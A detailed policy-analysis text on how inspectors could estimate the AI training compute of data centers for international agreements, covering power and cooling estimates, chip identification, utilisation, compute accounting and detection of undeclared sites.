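Sometimes nobody will tell an inspector how much power a building has, or the inspector doubts the answer. Almost all the electricity ends up as heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove, so the size of that equipment provides another estimate. Epoch AI makes such estimates from satellite images. It identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then converts these features into the capacity of each unit:

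**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow through the towers, as listed in a permit, corresponds to about 212 MW.

Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly exact in both. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to fit the reference data, so its errors on other facilities are probably larger. A further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.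 In theory, the same equipment could have half or twice the predicted capacity, depending on how the operator runs it.

An error of a factor of 1.4 is too large to show whether the example hall has power for more chips. If the model gave 20 MW, the likely range would be 14 to 28 MW, enough for 9,800 to 19,300 H100s. The hall might have no spare power, or enough to nearly double its chips. Inspectors on site can get a more accurate estimate by reading each unit's capacity from its nameplate, but they still need to know how much of the equipment is backup.

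The largest errors come from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Epoch AI got 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin by applying its model for cooling towers to units that turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The mistake was noticeable because 1.5 GW is unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for it ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The model gives no estimate for Amazon's standard buildings, which show no obvious fans from above but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

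Several independent estimates are better than one. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI used six sources, including reports of the site's power and calculations Epoch AI made from the cooling equipment and chips. These estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power at 103 MW per building, which implies a PUE of just over 1.4. Oracle, which owns the chips, later said six buildings represented 618 MW, which is also 103 MW each.

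The Abilene figures also test the conversion to chips. Dividing 103 MW by 1,200 watts and 1.74 gives about 49,300 B200s per building, close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI expected. The highest of the six estimates would have given 64,000, and the lowest 47,000. The close match suggests that the method works well when the inspector already knows the chip, though it is weaker evidence than it looks because the factor of 1.74 comes from the same type of rack.

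Abilene also shows that finished equipment may not be in use. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in March 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a post by Oracle in April implied that only about 200 MW was operating, the capacity of the first two buildings. Epoch AI then moved its estimated date for the next stage from 1 April to late May. An estimate of computing capacity based on all four buildings would have been double the capacity in use.

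### Which chips, and what they are doing

Power alone can't identify a chip model. A 20 MW supply could run either 13,750 H100s or 5,500 Rubins, so an inspector who can't tell which are inside is left with a 3.6-fold range in total 8-bit speed. Dividing a rack's power by the number of chips in it narrows the range, because the result is about 3.2 kW for a Rubin and 1.3 kW for an H100. But it is only about 1.4 kW for a B200 in Meta's racks, so an operator could make a B200 pass for an H100 by setting it to use less power.

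Power draw is also weak evidence of whether the chips are training, though Baker and colleagues suggest that it might help to distinguish developing a model from running one. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause together to exchange results, and start again, so the hall's power draw rises and falls in a recognisable pattern.

However, operators now remove these pulses for reasons unrelated to inspections, since large swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid. Meta's software fills the pauses with dummy calculations that can draw up to 800 watts per chip. In Meta's tests, it eliminated the pulses and slowed training by less than 3%. Nvidia builds energy storage into its newer power supplies. This largely evens out the draw, and it cut the peak by 30% in a test with a language model. A steady meter reading is therefore not evidence against training. Where operators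 use dummy calculations, a high reading includes some power that did no useful work.

A persistently low reading is more informative. The example hall's servers draw 2.3 MW when idle and 9.9 MW during a language-model run like the one at Brookhaven. If readings from a trustworthy meter stayed near the idle level for 90 days, the hall can't have completed a large training run in that time, whatever its inventory.

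An unexpectedly high power reading can reveal undeclared equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes looking for energy use above what an operator's reports would suggest. The example hall's declared chips account for at most 14.5 MW of IT power, even at the makers' ratings. If a meter showed 16 MW, other equipment would be using at least 1.5 MW, enough for about 1,000 H100s or 400 Rubins. Since H100 servers don't reach their rating in practice, the real excess would probably be closer to 4 MW. It might come from ordinary processors or storage, but the operator would have to show the inspectors where the power was going.

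## From peak speed to the size of a training run

Inspectors can calculate a hall's theoretical maximum from the number of chips it holds and the speed of each one. To get a plausible maximum, they also need the formula's other two factors, utilisation and time, which no label or datasheet gives. Utilisation is the harder of the two to estimate. It differed almost fivefold between two recent projects that trained models on the same chip, Nvidia's GH200.

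### What utilisation measures

Developers calculate utilisation from how quickly a model works through its training text, which software first splits into tokens (words or parts of words):

**utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)**

The FLOP per token is roughly six times the number of parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes two of the six to processing the token, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and about four to working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only these active parameters count.

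The AI company Reflection gives all the figures for such a calculation in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its model Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and its initial training covered 23.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Utilisation counts only the operations the model needs. It excludes repeated calculations, which chips sometimes perform because they discarded intermediate results to save memory. Baker and colleagues distinguish this measure, model FLOP utilisation, from hardware FLOP utilisation, which includes the repeated calculations.

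Published figures usually describe utilisation while a run is working. But runs also crash, restart and repeat lost work. Engineers call the share of a run's duration that contributes to the finished model its goodput. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) divides a model's FLOP by both utilisation and goodput to find how much peak-speed computing a run consumed. An inspector who counts time in calendar days therefore needs the product of the two:

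**U = utilisation while running × goodput**

### Where the rest of the peak goes

Part of the loss occurs inside each chip. A datasheet speed assumes that the chip runs at its top clock rate, but chips slow down when they get too hot or use too much power. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100 continuously multiplying large matrices averaged 1,352 MHz, while the datasheet speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s assumes 1,830 MHz. At 1,352 MHz, the chip could not have exceeded 74% of its peak speed even with perfect software. Weather also has a small effect. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

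Chips also wait for data from their own memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) distinguishes work limited by arithmetic from work limited by memory. In memory-limited work, monitoring software can report a chip as busy while its utilisation drops.

In a large run, chips also wait for each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the overhead of exchanging data at about 10–15% with 64 chips, and larger models need more exchanges. On a cluster of 512 chips, scattering a job at random across the network can make it two to three times slower.

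Software mistakes can reduce utilisation just as much. Pedersen and colleagues describe a run on 256 H100s in which utilisation rose 2.5-fold after the engineers removed a debugging option that someone had left switched on.

Failures and restarts account for the remaining loss. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days, and the run was interrupted 103 times. Causes included power faults, broken network cards, storage problems and an expired login credential. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step, but the run then needed another 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. Reflection estimates that a typical restart used up about an hour in total, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before it had regained full speed.

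Goodput over the whole run was 77%. Reflection relaunched the run with all its fixes for the last fifth of the training steps and reached 92%. A competent operator can therefore avoid much of this loss, although Reflection needed more than two weeks of failures to learn how.

### What recent runs achieved

The table compares utilisation while running, always as a share of the chip's 16-bit peak. The figure for Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 model, comes second-hand from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). The GH200 row covers two small language models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). The H200 row comes from a short test in *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026), which adapts a mixture-of-experts model to Indian languages. The remaining H100 rows are averages for research jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied.

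| Training run | Chips | Utilisation while running |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | H100 clusters | 38–43% |
| Small language models | 80–160 GH200s | 39–42% |
| Mixture of experts, Indian languages | 128 H200s | 26% |
| 49 research jobs | 1,024 H100s each | 35% |
| 33 research jobs | 2,944 H100s each | 24% |
| 9 research jobs | 5,888 H100s each | 14% |
| Beam, initial training | 6,144 GB300s | 21% at full speed, 18% on average |
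| Beam, later training on long texts | GB300s | 8–14% |

Larger clusters tend to reach a smaller share of their peak speed, but size explains only part of the difference. In the same set of research jobs, runs on 1,536 chips averaged 12% of peak, less than runs on 5,888 chips. Llama 3.1 reached about 40% on large clusters, while Beam, two years later and on newer chips, reached half that.

Model design probably explains some of the gap. Mixture-of-experts models need fewer FLOP to reach a given quality, but chips run them less efficiently. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* compared several such designs on 64 chips. Up to about 10^22 FLOP, one design with fewer active parameters led when the designs were compared by FLOP, but the result changed when they were compared by hardware time. A developer may reasonably accept low utilisation if the resulting model is better.

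Typical utilisation is also lower than the best results. Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs on a group of large clusters at NVIDIA averaged about 20% utilisation over two weeks, well below the 35–50% that they say engineers consider healthy. Utilisation data covered only about a fifth of the clusters' work, so the true average could be higher or lower.

Unusually high utilization figures may be wrong. One job on 288 chips had a reported utilization of 54%, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the group. Its software had overcounted the model's operations about threefold, and the corrected figure was 18%. An operator could make the same mistake in good faith when declaring a run to inspectors.

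### Testing the estimate on disclosed runs

When a developer publishes both chip-hours and training compute, readers can compare the theoretical maximum with the reported compute. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian language model, gives about 250,000 chip-hours, mostly on A100s, and 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. At the A100's 16-bit peak, the maximum would be 250,000 × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion FLOP/s, or 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The implied utilisation is 20%.

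*Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) gives both numbers for models trained on images of brain tissue. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) repeats Meta's chip-hours and approximate token counts for two models, Scout and Maverick. Each has 17 billion active parameters, so their training compute can be estimated at six FLOP per parameter per token. The figures for Beam and for the larger of the two small language models trained on GH200s come from the same rule.

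| Run | Chip-hours | Maximum at 16-bit peak (FLOP) | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied utilisation, 16-bit | Implied utilisation, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (GH200) | 6,300 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 9.0 × 10^21 | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (H100) | 2.38 million | 8.5 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 26% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Scout (H100) | 5.0 million | 1.8 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 23% | 11% |
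| EngGPT2 (mostly A100) | 250,000 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 20% | – |
| Beam, initial training (GB300) | 3.2 million | 2.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 13% | 6% |
| Brain-image models (GH200) | 316,000 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^22 | 8% | 4% |

The theoretical maximum was 2.5 to 12 times the real figure. An inspector who assumed 40% of the 16-bit peak would not have underestimated any of the models. The estimate would have been almost exactly right for the small language model and too high for all the others, by a factor of 1.5 for Maverick and almost five for the brain-image models.

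Some rows are better tests than others. *EngGPT2* calculates its total by multiplying the chips' measured speed by the chip-hours, so its two numbers aren't independent. Beam is a better test, because Reflection reports its utilisation separately. Without the 1.7 days that the cluster spent on other work during the run, the implied utilisation is 13.9%, the same as Reflection's average of 18% multiplied by its goodput of 77%.

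How much the result matters depends on the limit. *EngGPT2* notes that its model's training compute is well below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An inspector could have confirmed this from the chip-hours alone, because they give a theoretical maximum of only 1/36 of the threshold. Scout's theoretical maximum is above the threshold, but its probable training compute is less than half of it, so an inspector's conclusion about whether Scout exceeded the threshold would have depended on the assumed utilisation.

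### Matching utilisation to the number format

The last two columns of the table differ because the same useful work is a smaller share of a higher peak. An inspector who multiplies a utilisation figure measured in one number format by the peak speed in another will get the wrong answer. For example, applying Llama 3.1's 40% to the H100's 8-bit peak gives twice the speed that Meta achieved.

Pedersen and colleagues saw this effect during a run on 6,144 GB200 chips. The run normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. When the engineers switched to 16-bit numbers alone to look for bugs, the chips completed about as many useful operations per second as before, but reported utilisation rose because the 16-bit peak is lower.

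*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures training with 4-bit numbers against the 16-bit peak, and notes that the figure can then exceed 100%. Some large training runs have used 4-bit numbers. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained that model with them on at least 16 trillion tokens, and the error was on average within 0.4% of that from 16-bit training.

Lower precision also speeds up real work by less than the datasheet implies. Pedersen and colleagues measured 8-bit matrix multiplication on a GB200 at about 1.84 times the speed of 16-bit, compared with the datasheet's factor of two. The rest of a training run, including data exchange between chips, may not speed up at all.

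### A value for the plausible maximum

For the example hall, a reasonable utilisation to assume is 40% of the 8-bit peak. Llama 3.1's training reached at most 43% of the 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak. If 8-bit numbers made the whole run 1.84 times as fast, utilisation would be 43% × 1.84 ÷ 2, or just under 40% of the 8-bit peak. This estimate assumes a very good operator, and that an H100 gains as much from 8-bit numbers as the GB200 did in the test.

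This figure is generous because it implies 792 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, or 80% of the H100's 16-bit peak, and none of the runs in the tables comes close to that. But the plausible maximum is meant to describe what a competent operator could do, and an operator who wanted the largest possible run could choose a model design that suits the hardware. Using Beam's 13% instead would reward operators for being or appearing inefficient.

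A higher utilization rate is harder to defend. Baker and colleagues say that about 50% is common in training, but 50% of the H100's 8-bit peak equals its full 16-bit peak. An inspector who wants an indisputable figure should use the theoretical maximum.

Over 90 days, the hall's 10,000 H100s could perform 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP at their 8-bit peak. They would perform 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 20%. An operator using 16-bit numbers at 40% of the 16-bit peak would also achieve 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The next table shows how long the hall would need to reach each threshold.

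| Training compute | At 8-bit peak | At 40% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 1.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 14 hours | 35 hours | 2.9 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6 days | 15 days | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 58 days | 146 days | 292 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.6 years | 4 years | 8 years |

Within 90 days, the hall could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP at any of these utilisations. To reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in that time, it would need to exceed 65% of the 8-bit peak, which is more than the H100's peak 16-bit speed. A single 90-day run therefore could not practically reach the threshold, but a five-month run could.

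### One cluster or several

So far the calculation has treated all 10,000 chips as one cluster, which is correct only if the network lets them work on the same model. If the hall consists of separate clusters, its total capacity stays the same, but the largest single run is limited to what the fastest cluster can do.

Links between chips get slower with distance. In the GB300 racks that Reflection used, each chip can send about 900 gigabytes per second to the other chips in its rack, but only 50 to chips in other racks. Reflection therefore arranged the work so that the most frequent exchanges stayed inside a rack. Some data still has to cross between racks, including the gradients, the numbers each copy of the model uses to adjust its parameters.

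An inspector can see much of this without touching any software. Servers meant for large training runs need fast network ports, and the cables from those ports lead to switches. If no cables connect the switches of two groups of racks, the groups are separate. If cables do connect them, the inspector can count the cables and determine each port's speed from the switch model.

An operator can join two clusters with few cables. Suppose the example hall consists of two halves of 5,000 chips each, and the operator trains a model with 100 billion parameters. Each half processes eight million tokens, which takes 1.2 seconds at 40% utilisation. The halves then exchange one 16-bit number per parameter, or 200 gigabytes. A single cable carrying 50 gigabytes per second would take four seconds, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Forty cables would take 0.1 seconds and slow the run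 by about 8%. If every chip has a port of that speed, 40 cables are less than 1% of those serving each half, so having few cables between two clusters does not prove that they are separate.

Scher and Thiergart propose using this bottleneck deliberately. An agreement could require operators to divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside link could handle users' questions and a model's answers, but not gradients. If a group in the example could send only one gigabit per second, exchanging 200 gigabytes would take 27 minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

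Such limits would greatly reduce the estimate. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, a group of 128 H100s could complete a run of 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 6.2 × 10^25 for the undivided hall. Scher and Thiergart think operators could install the limits with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. However, training methods that exchange data less often, which developers also want for training across several sites, would weaken the limits.

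Cabling is also easier to change than chips. An operator could cable two clusters together in the days after a visit, or connect groups that are already cabled by changing the network software, which can take less than a day. When estimating future capacity, an inspector should treat groups as one cluster unless something keeps them apart, such as a seal on the unused ports or a camera over the switches.

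Some chips in a cluster may not take part in the main run. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, which did less important work until a failure occurred. The 6,144 chips in its main run would therefore have come from 96 racks containing 6,912 chips. An inspector should count the spares, because an operator could add them to the run and accept slower recovery from failures.

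### How long a run can last

The example's 90-day duration is an assumption. Beam's initial training took 21.9 days. NVIDIA's run on 6,144 GB200 chips lasted at least 711 hours, or about 30 days, judging by the training period that Pedersen and colleagues examined. At 40% utilisation, the example hall would complete 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 21.9 days and 2.1 × 10^25 in 30.

After initial training, Reflection put Beam through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. This stage used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, or roughly seven million chip-hours, more than twice as many as initial training. Around 80% of those chips generated the model's attempts and the rest updated its parameters, so utilisation figures from initial training don't apply to this stage. An inspector who assumes that training ends after three or four weeks would miss most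 of the chip-hours that went into Beam.

There is an economic reason to doubt very long runs. A developer who starts later can use better methods. Suppose the developer has to finish by a certain date and can't change methods during the run, and better methods multiply the value of each FLOP by g every year. Waiting a little longer makes all the remaining computing more valuable but leaves less of it. The two effects balance when the length of the run is:

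**best length in years = 1 ÷ ln(g)**

Scher and colleagues cite research that puts g at about three, which gives a best run length of 0.91 years, or 11 months. A developer planning a longer run would get a better model by the same date if it started later. If the operator could also replace its chips, and chips did 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, the trend that Scher and Thiergart cite, g would rise to 4.8 and the best length would fall to under eight months.

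In 11 months at 40% utilisation, the example hall could complete a run of 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Even running at its full 8-bit peak for that time, it would reach only 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The hall therefore could not complete a run large enough to break a ban set at 10^27 FLOP, at least while methods keep improving at that rate.

The argument describes what makes sense for a developer, but a state might have reasons to act differently. Under an agreement that restricted research as well as training, methods would improve more slowly, so long runs would become more attractive. If g were 1.5, the best length would be about two and a half years. Developers can also change some methods partway through a run, which reduces the benefit of waiting.

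### Past capacity and future capacity

An inspector may want to know what the hall could train in the next 90 days or what it could have trained in the last 90. The future estimate starts from the chips now in the hall. The past estimate depends on when each chip began working:

**past capacity = U × (peak speed of each chip × time since its installation, added up over all chips)**

Suppose the operator installed the 10,000 H100s in four batches of 2,500, which had been running for 90, 60, 30 and 15 days when the inspectors arrived. The chips would have provided 487,500 chip-days, compared with 900,000 if all of them had run for 90 days. At 40% of the 8-bit peak, the hall's capacity over the past 90 days would be 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just over half of its capacity for the next 90.

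A single run could use all of that only if it could expand as new chips arrived. Operators can do this to some extent. During Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection several times changed the number and arrangement of the chips that updated the model, without losing progress. If the run had to stay the same size, the operator's best option would have been 5,000 chips for 60 days, which gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Both figures are above 10^25, but for a smaller hall, an installation record could determine whether the estimate exceeds that level.

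A chip's running time counts from the date it started work, which inspectors usually have to infer. The maker's shipping date sets the earliest possible start. Delivery records narrow the range, and a trustworthy power meter would show the hall's consumption rising as each batch came into use. Without any evidence, the inspector has to assume that every chip was there for as long as it could have been.

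An inventory can also understate past capacity, because the operator may have removed chips before the visit. If 3,000 more H100s had run in the hall for the first 60 of the 90 days, they would have added 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, enough for a training run prohibited by a 10^25 FLOP limit. Inspectors could not detect this by counting the remaining chips, but they might from shipping logs, empty racks or old meter readings.

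Future capacity is also uncertain because the operator may add chips after the inspectors leave. Spare power limits how many it can add, and regular visits or cameras at the doors can shorten the time it has to add them.

### Compute accounting

All these figures describe what a hall could have done. To check whether it could have completed a forbidden run on top of its declared work, inspectors can subtract verified chip-hours from the total, a method called compute accounting.

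At 40% of its 8-bit peak, an H100 performs 2.85 × 10^18 useful FLOP in an hour. The table gives the chip-hours a forbidden run would need and the share of the example hall's 21.6 million chip-hours that the operator would have to account for to rule out such a run.

| Forbidden run | Chip-hours needed | Share the operator must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 350,000 | 98.4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.5 million | 84% |
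| 10^26 FLOP | 35 million | none, because the hall has too few |

If inspectors used the theoretical maximum instead, a run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 1.4 million chip-hours, and the operator would have to account for 93.5% of its chip-hours. Under either assumption, a ban at 10^24 FLOP leaves little room for repairs, experiments or idle time.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the subtraction. In the simplest, inspectors verify how many operations the declared work required and convert them into chip-hours:

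**chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)**

Inspectors can obtain the declared FLOP from the model's design and the amount of data, or by rerunning parts of the work on a computer that both sides trust. To determine the available chip-hours, they can put a meter on each server's power supply and protect it with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. The meters also let them exclude chips that were switched off.

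The assumed utilisation has to be high. If inspectors assumed 20% and the operator secretly achieved 40%, half of the chip-hours credited to declared work would have been free for something else. But a high assumption makes honest, inefficient operators look guilty. If the operator of the example hall carries out a permitted run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation, the run takes 21.1 million chip-hours, almost all the hall has. Inspectors who assume 40% will credit it with only 10.5 million. The other 11 million will appear unexplained, enough for a secret run as large as the permitted one.

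This would be a common problem. Beam's initial training achieved about 6% of its chips' 8-bit peak, so inspectors who assumed 40% would have credited Reflection with less than a sixth of the chip-hours it used. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed percentage on what similar work has achieved on similar clusters, and helping operators reach it. They acknowledge that such help transfers technology to a rival. Inspectors could also use the 16-bit peak if the operator proved it had trained in 16-bit, which would double the credit for Beam without changing the assumed percentage.

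Another way is to estimate from measurements how many operations the chips actually performed, including repeated ones, and compare that with the declared work. Chips that are merely waiting then don't raise suspicion. Measuring the operations is difficult because the power an operation needs varies with the number format, the temperature and the amount of data the chip moves. Repeated calculations create another gap between the measured and declared figures. If a run recalculates all its intermediate results, as Beam's reinforcement learning did, it performs about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. An agreement would have to allow for the extra third or forbid the recalculation, which would make training less efficient.

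The counters built into Nvidia's chips could help estimate utilisation. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of time that a chip's matrix units are active by its clock rate as a share of the maximum. This requires no knowledge of the model, and on the 6,144-chip run the estimate agreed with the developers' own figures to within one percentage point on average. It doesn't identify the number format, though, so a reading of 25% on an H100 could mean 247 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit or 495 trillion in 8-bit. Like the chips' power readings, the counter readings pass through the operator's software.

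In the remaining approach, inspectors compare each server's power use or data traffic over time with the pattern they expect from the declared work. Chip-hours that fit the pattern count as explained, even if the work was inefficient. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping the pattern the same. Software can already shape such patterns. Meta, for example, uses dummy calculations to smooth its power draw.

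An agreement could avoid part of this argument by limiting the chip-hours used to train a model instead of the FLOP. Shavit lists chip-hours among the quantities a rule could use. Inspectors would then not need a utilisation figure to decide whether a run was too large. However, a fixed chip-hour limit would allow an efficient operator a much larger run than an inefficient one, and it would need a conversion for each new chip.

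## Chips outside the inspected floor or missing from sales records

If inspectors counted and identified every chip in the example hall without a single mistake, they would know the capacity of the rooms they had entered. But compute limits apply to models and their developers, so what matters is a sum:

**operator's capacity = inspected floor + other rooms + operator's other sites + unknown sites**

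A better count improves only the first term, and the other terms can matter even if they are small. At 40% of their 8-bit peak, about 1,600 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. An operator could therefore use 10,000 declared chips only for permitted work and still break a ban at that level with a sixth as many undeclared chips elsewhere.

### Other rooms in the building

To check for rooms they haven't seen, nuclear inspectors use design information verification, in which the operator hands over drawings of the plant and inspectors check that the building matches them. This works best during construction, while pipes and cables are still visible. Baker and colleagues propose the same procedure for data centers.

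Inspectors can start by measuring the building from outside, adding up the rooms inside and looking for floor area that the drawings don't explain. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents occupies roughly 2,000 square metres, which is about 6.4 square metres for each of the example hall's 313 racks. At that density, the 21 Vera Rubin racks that the building's spare power could supply would need only about 130 square metres, or 7% of the floor.

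Electricity gives a more sensitive check, because those 21 racks would draw 4.8 MW, almost a quarter of the building's IT power. Inspectors can follow the cables from the main switchboard to each panel and from the panels to the racks. Every heavy cable should end at equipment they have seen. They can also compare the main meter with the meters for the counted rooms. Any difference left after allowing for cooling and losses is power used outside those rooms.

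Suppose the hall draws 14 MW and this comparison is accurate to 2%. Inspectors could then miss up to 280 kW, enough to power about 190 H100s or 78 Rubins. The Rubins would provide about 690 H100-equivalents, less than half the number needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP. The comparison would therefore rule out a hidden room large enough for such a run, provided the room was drawing power at the time and had no separate power supply.

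Cooling pipes and bundles of network cable that run through a wall can point inspectors to hidden equipment, even when that equipment is switched off. The absence of network cables is weaker evidence that no chips are hidden, because a room full of chips can train a model without any connection to the main cluster.

The host may also refuse to open a room that appears on the drawings. Inspectors can then use the room's power supply to calculate the most chips it could hold. A room with a 2 MW supply could hold up to 1,400 H100s or about 560 Rubins, so its estimate should run from zero to 4,900 H100-equivalents. At the upper end, with Rubins, the room could complete 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A host that wants a smaller estimate could let inspectors put a meter on the supply.

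### The operator's other sites

A large operator usually has several data centers. If it declares them all, inspectors can check each one and add up the results. It is harder to decide which chips to count toward a developer, because many developers rent them. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and it finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. An inventory of the chips such a developer owns would miss almost all of its capacity. Inspectors would also need its rental contracts, including those with data centers abroad.

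The sum gives the total compute available to the operator. Whether the operator could use all of it to train one model depends on the links between the sites.

Suppose the two halves of the example hall were in different cities and together trained the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, exchanging 200 gigabytes after each 1.2-second step. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, each exchange would take 160 seconds, so the chips would work less than 1% of the time.

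The operator could instead train a separate copy of the model at each site, with many steps between merges. The table shows the share of time the chips would spend working if they stopped during every exchange.

| Link between the sites | One exchange | After every step | After every 100 steps | After every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 0.7% | 43% | 79% |
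| 100 gigabits per second | 16 seconds | 7% | 88% | 97% |
| 1,000 gigabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 43% | 99% | 99.7% |

Distance itself hardly matters. A signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which is negligible beside these times.

However, the table doesn't account for the copies drifting apart when exchanges are rare. The merged model may then need more training to reach the same quality. Koopmanschap and Barten name training over slow links as one of the trends that will make compute limits harder to maintain, but they don't estimate how much extra training it might need. This inefficiency matters a great deal to anyone predicting how capable the model will be, but less to an inspector checking a legal limit, because the limit applies to all operations, including those that a less efficient method wastes.

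The method could also let an operator combine very small sites. Each site has to hold a full copy of the model and the other values that training stores for each parameter, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 1.6 terabytes, which fits in the 8 terabytes of memory on 100 H100s. A model ten times as large would need 16 terabytes and wouldn't fit.

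With many sites instead of two, each site has to send almost twice as much data per exchange. If the sites worked for ten minutes between exchanges over 10-gigabit lines, their chips would be busy about two-thirds of the time. About 25 sites with 100 H100s each could then complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. This estimate accounts only for the chips and network links, so it doesn't show that an operator could coordinate the sites for three months or that the resulting model would be any good.

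Training across sites may be easier to notice than training in one building. In a single cluster, the chips exchange results over the internal network, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that little of the traffic leaving the cluster would reveal a training run. Two sites that exchanged 200 gigabytes after every 500 steps over a 10-gigabit line would each send the other about 23 terabytes a day. Inspectors could look for such traffic or for contracts for the lines, although a data center with many customers may have similar traffic for ordinary reasons.

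Inspectors should add up the compute at all the operator's sites to get the theoretical maximum. If they know the speed of the links, they can reduce the plausible maximum to account for time lost exchanging data between sites. They can safely treat the sites as separate only if something prevents this exchange, such as the limits on outside connections that Scher and Thiergart propose.

### Sites that nobody has declared

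Inspectors can't check an inventory or walk the floor at a site they don't know about, so they depend on what outsiders can notice. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that outsiders can find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

Cooling equipment is the feature that best distinguishes a data center from other buildings in satellite images. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building stands out. Smaller facilities can use equipment that is also common on hospitals and supermarkets.

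The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the largest run each facility could complete in 90 days at 40% of its 8-bit peak.

| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centers worldwide above this power | Largest 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | 335–1,325 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 1,325–30,000 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
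| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 | 6.2 × 10^23 |

Even the smallest of these facilities, which fits in a 12-metre container, could exceed 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval.

The evidence for the 10 MW boundary is thin. It comes from a classifier that Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centers. The classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are still compatible with a detection rate of up to about 53% for small sites. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real boundary could be anywhere in that range.

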